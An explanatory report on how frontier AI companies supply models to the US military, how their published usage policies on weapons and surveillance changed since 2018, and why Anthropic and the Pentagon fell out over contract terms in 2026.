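# Political scrutiny of AI companies' work with the US military, and its effect on how those companies govern themselves

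## What do frontier AI companies supply to the US military, and who oversees it?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell the US military access to those models. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, won Pentagon awards in July 2025. Older military AI tended to do one job, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write code or draft a battle plan, and the customer chooses which. Unlike a missile maker, a lab may not know what its product is used for, and much of the political argument about these sales starts from that uncertainty.

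The argument became a public fight in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. That formal finding excludes a supplier from covered defense work. Judges, members of Congress, lab employees and outside groups have since become involved. The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, although a formal name change requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Here, "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

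### What the military does with the models

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company's military customers were using its models for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In intelligence work, a model can translate and condense far more material than a team of analysts could read. In a simulation, it can play the adversary or vary the scenario. Planners can use it to draft and compare courses of action, and cyber units can use it to search code for flaws. None of these uses requires a model to fire a weapon, though a summary or draft plan may well inform a decision to strike. Gates (2026) wrote in *Legal Report* that the Pentagon was reportedly using Claude in the war against Iran only days after announcing its break with Anthropic.

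More people use the models for office work. Most people in the department who use these models do so through GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for service members, civilian staff and contractors. The platform began with Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff have also used it to build agents, which are programs that carry out a task over several steps. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, counted hundreds of thousands of these agents in the first six months.

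Officials have counted GenAI.mil's users in different ways. The Pentagon announced more than one million unique users after two months (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but he was probably giving the number who had ever used the platform. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used it almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*).

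That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer said GenAI.mil had drawn more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform was lower, so it may have been out of date. Half a million remains the best figure for habitual use.

### How the models reach the military

The simplest route is a direct contract. On July 14, 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its awards to the four labs, each with a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the government may spend under the award, not the amount it has spent. The CDAO (2025) said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks, across warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The announcement listed no uses that the companies had ruled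 out. Several labs have since signed further agreements covering classified networks, with terms of their own. GenAI.mil started on unclassified networks, and Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret ones.

Labs also reach the military through cloud providers. Gates quotes Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, who pointed out that Claude runs on Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud servers and that both providers are defense contractors. Conner worried that if the Pentagon could force its contractors to drop a lab altogether, the lab would have nowhere to run its models.

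A third way for a lab's model to reach the military is through an integrator, a company that builds a larger system and puts the model inside it. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which the military uses for command and control, following events on the battlefield and combining intelligence from many sources. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In November 2024, Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers. In such arrangements, the lab may have no contract with the unit that uses its model, and may learn about a particular use only from the integrator.

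The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has been the natural place to ask who is responsible for this work, but it has recently become less transparent. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs would continue uninterrupted. But the office's website now names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who directs the Maven program. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail."

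### Four layers of control

Four kinds of rules apply to any use of a model: statutes, Pentagon policy, the contract, and the company's own usage policy. They differ mainly in who can change and enforce them.

Statutes are the hardest rules to change, because both chambers of Congress must pass any change and the president must sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto. Courts can enforce them. Most of the relevant statutes concern the use of force, spying or procurement, and they predate language models by decades.

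Pentagon policy consists of directives, instructions and memoranda that bind the department's people. The secretary can rewrite them without Congress's approval, and the president can order him to. Trump did so on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to revise their rules accordingly. Its closing clause disclaims any right enforceable in court, so a citizen or company that thinks the Pentagon has ignored the memorandum has no case on that ground alone.

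A contract binds both sides, and either can go to court over it. Anthropic's 2024 contract, renewed in 2025, ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Gates. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Unless another clause adds limits, a contract with this language permits whatever statute and Pentagon policy permit. Because the Pentagon writes its own policy, it partly sets its own limits. The administration defends this arrangement. Its June memorandum bases trust in the military on a chain of command that runs up to elected leaders, and says troops must know their tools will be "available when they matter most".

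The company's usage policy, its published rules for customers, is the easiest layer to change because the lab can rewrite it quickly. It binds a military customer only to the extent that the contract incorporates it. The lab also runs technical controls around its model, known as the safety stack. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers screen inputs and outputs and can block a request, whereas a contract clause only gives the lab grounds for complaint after someone breaks it. Monitoring lets staff look for misuse afterwards, provided that they can see the traffic.

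For the same reason, the safety stack is the part of a lab's controls most likely to conflict with the White House's June memorandum. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The text does not mention refusals, but it could arguably cover an update that made a model turn down more requests. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

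### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is the Pentagon policy mentioned most often in the dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The department reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen.

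The central requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much judgment this requires depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted, because the directive sets no minimum level and does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for a defined time, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgment.

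The directive also sets engineering and procedural requirements. Weapons must go through realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. They must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need a second approval before fielding, when the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the undersecretary for research and engineering.

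Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking materiel (equipment and incoming munitions, not people), or systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as jamming. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon, among other things. The last exclusion matters for frontier labs because a language model that ranks possible targets for an analyst is not obviously a weapon system, so on a plain reading the directive may not apply to it.

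The directive also does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported at the time. Some defense leaders have argued against restricting the US, saying it may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly the Pentagon applies its own review process, because it has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

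The June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* made a modest proposal to tighten the definitions in the update, because people in the debate routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

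### Surveillance law and the gap for bought data

Several older laws limit surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars troops from civilian law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, ranks below these laws. It allows intelligence agencies, including the military's own, to collect information about Americans only by procedures that the attorney general has approved.

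These rules mostly restrict how the government takes information through wiretaps, searches and demands to phone companies. Commercial brokers also sell location histories from phone apps, browsing records and other data, and no federal statute generally requires agencies to get a warrant before buying it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone carrier, but that case concerned records the government had compelled a company to hand over. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought, and that its staff had received permission to search Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years. The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities counts information that anyone can buy as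 publicly available. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

Five searches in two and a half years is a small number, perhaps partly because such searches took people time. A capable model can join millions of bought records into profiles of individuals with little human effort. The key question in the labs' contracts is whether this counts as "domestic surveillance", because a promise to obey the law does not rule it out. The White House memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called the memorandum's assurances on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). That is a harsh reading, since the memorandum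 does restate real duties, but its wording adds no protection for bought data because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids.

### What Congress can do

The one law Congress regularly uses to change these rules is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version, and a provision becomes law only if it remains in the version the two chambers negotiate and the president signs that version. News reports of committee votes therefore appear well before the provisions could become law, as with the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

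Separate appropriations bills supply the money. The Pentagon may not spend what Congress has not appropriated, so a single sentence forbidding the use of funds for some purpose can stop a program outright. Such a ban usually expires with the fiscal year, and Congress has to pass it again to keep it in force.

The other tools produce information. Officials and company executives answer questions at hearings, which are held in public or, if the matter is secret, behind closed doors. Committees can subpoena people who decline to come. Letters are quicker but weaker, because a senator writing alone cannot compel a reply. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of hurrying the new version of Directive 3000.09. In the letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would mitigate those risks if it shortened testing or curtailed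 human judgment. His six questions covered friendly fire, the safety of civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether allies had received briefings, according to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026). He asked for answers by June 26.

Congress can also require reports by law. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which must study where the technology is heading and what adversaries might do with it, and report to Congress by early 2027. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought the deadline might force a sprawling department to prepare. The weakness of any such report is that the department writes it about itself, perhaps with the help of AI. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, writes that officials were boasting in June 2026 of using GenAI.mil to produce their reports to Congress.

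## How have the companies' published policies on military use changed since 2018?

Since 2018, most of the leading AI companies have loosened their published rules on military work. Google and OpenAI deleted their bans, Anthropic and Meta kept theirs but made exceptions for selected government customers, and xAI appears never to have had one. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed limits than they ever had before.

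Companies publish these rules in two kinds of document. Google's AI Principles are promises about what Google itself will build. A usage policy, such as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* or OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), sets rules for customers, who can lose access if they break them. Neither kind shows exactly what the military may do with a model, because a company can forbid a use on its website but allow it in a contract with one agency.

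### Google

Google published its principles on June 7, 2018. They followed months of debate among its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In the document, *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set out seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people. It then listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

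- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Most of these promises were qualified. The one on weapons covered technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". A missile's guidance system plainly fits that wording. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is harder to place, since its main purpose is to find things in video, even if an officer later uses the results to plan a strike. The promise on surveillance allowed any surveillance that respects international norms, but Google did not say which norms it meant. The company could still go ahead with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits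 "substantially outweigh the risks".

Google's 2018 AI principles excluded certain products but left the company free to sell others to the military. Google said it would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it would look for more such work.

The list stood for more than six years. It was still on Google's website on January 30, 2025, according to an archived copy consulted for the Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google removed it on February 4, only weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The timing may have been more than coincidence, but it is not evidence of a motive.

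Google gave its reasons in a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, Google DeepMind. They wrote that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since the principles were introduced in 2018, as Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported. They also argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The argument about democracies explains the change better, because the spread of a technology is a reason to revise rules about it but not in itself a reason to permit weapons.

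SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google replaced the four exclusions with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". One of the old exclusions, a 2018 promise to refuse any technology whose purpose contravened those principles, has become a promise of oversight that aims to respect them.

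International law allows many weapons and a good deal of surveillance, so Google can now build both without breaking its principles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced a firm commitment. The objection is fair as far as the wording goes, because nobody could tell from the new text whether Google would turn down a particular weapons project. Because the principles concern Google's own conduct, they contain no separate terms for government customers, and any firm limit on a military customer has to come from a contract.

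### OpenAI

OpenAI once had the clearest ban on military use of any of these companies. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company removed the words "military and warfare" in a rewrite of the page. It made no announcement, and the deletion became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

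OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that people all over the world were using its tools. He later added by email that some national security work fitted the company's mission, and mentioned a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson also told Verdict, a technology news site, that it had not been clear whether the old rule on "military" uses would have allowed such projects.

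The later explanation is more informative because OpenAI was already working with a Pentagon agency, which its own policy arguably prohibited. The changelog at the bottom of OpenAI's policy page still describes the January 2024 revision only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

Felix said that the ban on weapons, injury and the destruction of property applied to everyone, "including by the military". He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" would let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as the work did not involve weapons development, narrowly defined. She thought it disingenuous to help run a war while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, because command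 and control are part of how a weapon works.

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, observed that OpenAI's old policy had ruled out military activity as such, whereas the new one stressed compliance with the law, and much of what armies do is lawful. The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use" stems from the same difference. The old ban may have been weaker than it looked. The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and by January 2024 some military personnel appeared to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

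In October 2024, OpenAI described the work it had in mind more fully in *OpenAI's approach to AI and national security*. It listed its collaboration with DARPA, a project to cut administrative work at the US Agency for International Development, and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of which involved combat. It also promised "clear guardrails" and a measured approach.

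OpenAI changed its usage policy twice in 2025. In January it revised the policy to clarify what applicable laws prohibited, according to the changelog. In October it combined the rules for all its products into one set. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) banned developing, procuring or using weapons, including conventional ones. It also barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. For ordinary customers, these rules were stricter than those of January 2024, which had not mentioned conventional weapons or procurement. But OpenAI held its Pentagon award by then, and the public page did not show what the Pentagon could do under that award.

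#### The 2026 principles

OpenAI filled part of that gap on July 8, 2026, when it published separate principles for its national security work. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company said it was expanding its work with the United States and allied countries, particularly in cyber defense and biosecurity, and wanted to be open about how governments could use its technology. The principles apply to its existing work with the Department of War and to future partnerships.

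Under its *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) made without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade the law or oversight. The company does not categorically exclude intelligence operations, investigations or offensive military operations, reasoning that the same capability can serve attack or defense depending on the circumstances. Nor does it exclude targeting, though systems that automate substantial parts of it require "heightened scrutiny". These principles support Suchman's reading of the 2024 change, which was, if anything, too cautious.

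In its passage on force, OpenAI says it will not support systems that identify, select and engage targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It adds that appropriate judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". People must decide what type of target the system may attack, for how long, over what area and under what constraints. This approach is close to that of Directive 3000.09 and does not rule out some weapons that the directive would class as autonomous.

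OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published in February, used broader language. One of its red lines was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Read plainly, that covers every autonomous weapon, including one whose operator has set the target type, area and time limit. OpenAI describes the February restrictions as consistent with the July principles, which is true in the sense that a contract may be stricter than the policy behind it. But for a future customer with a different contract, the July wording permits more than the February red line suggested.

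The rule on surveillance is similarly loose. The principles reject domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", which does not rule out monitoring that some authority has approved and limited. They do not mention personal data bought from commercial brokers, though OpenAI's amended contract with the Pentagon does. They are more definite that OpenAI will not support the use of AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, to fabricate evidence, or to determine automatically that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention.

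OpenAI brought these principles into its general usage policy in a revision dated October 21, 2026, which took effect on November 20. The current policy still forbids developing, procuring or using weapons. It also forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to certain restrictions after considering who the partner is, what it proposes to do, what safeguards apply and what it will commit to. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

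OpenAI's rules now differ explicitly for government customers. A small company on the standard service may not use it to design a rifle or to analyse intelligence for the army. An approved agency may do things that the general policy forbids, within the limits in the national security principles, which OpenAI says all such customers must respect. The public can read these limits but usually cannot read the exceptions.

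### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6 of that year, banned certain uses but not military customers. The banned uses included producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The policy also forbade customers to track people's location, emotional state or communications without their consent, and listed "battlefield management applications", facial recognition and predictive policing as examples.

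In the same document, Anthropic reserved the right to adapt these rules, by contract, to the mission and legal powers of some government bodies, provided that it judged the contract and the safeguards adequate to limit the harm. It announced the first such exceptions that month in *Expanding access to Claude for government*, when it made two of its models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud service. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or give early warning of military activity.

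The company said that its general rules did not fit the missions and legal powers of governments, and that exceptions could allow beneficial uses while keeping its other restrictions. It wrote that advance warning of an attack could open "a window for diplomacy". The bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies.

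Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* explained how the company chose which exceptions to grant government agencies. Anthropic considered whether the model suited the task, what the agency could legally do, whether the agency was willing to keep talking to the company, what safeguards existed, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency was under. In December 2025 the page still gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example of a permitted exception, and listed domestic surveillance among the uses that remained prohibited.

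In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its commercial one, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit over the supply chain designation. The Pentagon policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the beginning.

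A member of the public who read the help page in December 2025 would have got a misleading idea of what the military could do with Claude, although the page can be read as consistent with these terms. Anthropic gave foreign intelligence only as an example, and a lawful military cyberattack may not count as "malicious". The page also stated that the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own risk scale, but the company had already placed its strongest public models at Level 3. Anthropic had probably just not updated the page to reflect the contracts.

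The court record shows that Anthropic went further in negotiations with the Pentagon that began in the autumn of 2025, agreeing to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not the two that had always applied. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published on February 27, states that the company supports all lawful national security uses of AI apart from those two, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its exceptions of June 2024 had been much narrower, barring even selected agencies from using Claude to design or use weapons of any kind.

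Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic was keeping the two limits because Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

#### Stricter rules for everyone else

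Anthropic's public policy became more detailed and in places stricter, even as the company loosened its terms for the Pentagon. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), effective September 15 of that year, added a section on attacks against computers and networks because, it said, models able to act on their own brought new risks, such as malware and large-scale abuse.

At about that time, Anthropic's limits on surveillance began to attract attention. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described them as having fewer exceptions than competitors' rules. OpenAI's policy then restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might not stop an agency with legal authority to monitor someone, while Anthropic's policy limited domestic surveillance even when it was lawful.

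Anthropic's next revision, the *Usage Policy* (2026), went further. The company announced it on October 8, 2026, and it took effect on November 12. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. It said they drew on misuse it had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and on Claude's growing ability to do long tasks independently. It did not give the dispute with the Pentagon as a reason.

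"Clarification" only partly describes the change to the rules on weapons. The previous version, as recorded in April in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), banned designing weapons and developing "weaponization and delivery processes". The current version also bans developing or operating software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and putting weapons on drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms. The old text could be read strictly as banning the arming of drones, but it is harder to read it as banning the operation of targeting software for a weapon that already exists.

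Anthropic's surveillance rule now covers monitoring a person's movements, online activities, communications or associations without consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". That last phrase matters because federal law has a gap for data that agencies buy. An ordinary customer who bought a set of phone locations and used Claude to track one person in it would break the policy, even if the purchase was legal. The policy still lists "battlefield management" among its prohibited examples, as it did in 2024.

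The public rules have become more permissive in at least one area, law enforcement. The 2024 policy banned every official law enforcement use except back-office work and the search for missing persons. The current policy does not prohibit law enforcement agencies from using AI for legal research and analysis, though it bans, among other things, using AI to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or prosecute.

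None of this necessarily applies to the military, because the policy still has the clause that lets Anthropic tailor its terms for government customers, in the same words as in 2024. Without that clause, the public rules would be hard to reconcile with what the company's customers do. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to build custom models for national security customers, who used Claude for "mission-critical applications". Some of that work would probably count as battlefield management if a commercial customer did it.

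### Meta and xAI

Meta's position is unusual because it lets people download the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run them on their own machines. Meta cannot monitor these users or cut off their access, so its acceptable use policy works mainly as a condition of the license. Since 2023 that policy has banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", which is as broad as the ban that OpenAI deleted.

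On November 4, 2024, Meta opened Llama to US government agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, gave patriotic and commercial reasons, arguing that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world's standard. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta said they had no permission. The episode showed that a license does little to control how a model is used once it is free to download, and it made Meta's ban on military use look odd, since the ban mainly restricted the American military.

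The exception allowed a wide range of work. Clegg's examples included Oracle's project to help technicians diagnose faults in aircraft and Scale AI's project to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta offered similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to more allies in Europe and Asia. Meta kept the ban for everyone else and repeated it in the policy for Llama 4 in April 2025, so a foreign army without an exception, or a private company working for such an army, still has no right to use the model.

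xAI, Elon Musk's company, has followed the simplest course. The 2025 version of its acceptable use policy asks customers to obey the law and not to harm people, and prohibits the development of biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. It does not single out military work, conventional weapons or surveillance by governments. xAI announced a version of its products for government customers, Grok for Government, in July 2025, and did not have to amend a military ban to do it. Its general rule against harming people would be awkward for an army if xAI read it literally, but the company has shown no sign of reading it that way.

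### The pattern, and the cases against it

In 2018 and for some years afterwards, company policies usually banned named categories of use, such as weapons or warfare. The companies now mostly decide case by case what each customer may do. Google relies on oversight and due diligence, OpenAI on approval, and Anthropic and Meta on exceptions. This gives them more room to support work that few people would object to, such as defending hospital networks against hackers. It also makes the limits harder for outsiders to check, because the important decisions are in contracts and internal reviews.

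A likely reason for most of the loosening is that the companies wanted government work that their old rules forbade or put in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to saying so, as each named particular government projects or agencies when it explained its change. Meta named its contractors. Google's motive has to be inferred, but its appeal to national security makes the inference reasonable. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" came too late to explain most of the loosening, since Hegseth issued his order in January 2026 and the main changes came between January 2024 and February 2025.

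Anthropic is an exception to the pattern in two ways. It made its public rules on weapons and surveillance stricter in 2026, and it refused to give up its last two limits on the Pentagon even when this put its government business at risk. By then, though, it had already loosened its terms for the military a great deal. OpenAI is a lesser exception. Its ban on weapons has become more specific since January 2024, and in 2026 it published limits for government customers, first as red lines for its Pentagon agreement in February and then as general principles in July.

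The table gives the main change in each company's rules, the most recent text, and the terms for US government customers.

| Company | Earlier rule | Present rule | Date | US government customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No weapons; no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | No category excluded; promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law | February 4, 2025 | No separate terms in the principles |
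| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use; no weapons development (until January 2024) | No weapons; no national security use without approval | Ban deleted January 10, 2024; present text in force November 20, 2026 | Case-by-case exceptions, within the July 2026 principles |
| Anthropic | No weapons design or production; no battlefield management or tracking without consent (June 2024) | Same bans, extended to targeting software, armed drones and analysis of data already collected | Government exceptions June 2024; present text in force November 12, 2026 | Tailored contracts; the Pentagon's have always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
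| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage use of Llama (2023) | Same ban, repeated for Llama 4 in April 2025 | Exception announced November 4, 2024 | Defense and national security agencies and their contractors may use Llama |
| xAI | No specific military ban | Obey the law, do not harm people, no weapons of mass destruction | 2025 version | No separate rule in the public policy |

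## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract term. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic agreed to everything except two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about who should have the final say over these uses. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, and Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its exceptions had never affected a government mission.

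### The January instruction

Hegseth made the Pentagon's position official on January 9, 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) set the goal of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wanted troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the department should worry more about moving too slowly than about "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't fully do what people intend.

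On the fifth page, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

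Anthropic had faced this demand since the previous autumn, when the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company that it must first drop all its usage restrictions for the department and its contractors. The dispute therefore predated Hegseth's memorandum, but the memorandum made a compromise harder because any exception for Anthropic would now depart from the secretary's written policy.

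### Three months of talks

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They exchanged emails from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which read the emails in Anthropic's lawsuit, called the private talks "staid and respectful". On January 15 Amodei set out his proposed guardrails and wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the military. Michael asked the company to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

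Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and was outraged by his answer. The two sides later gave very different accounts of a discussion about a hypothetical attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

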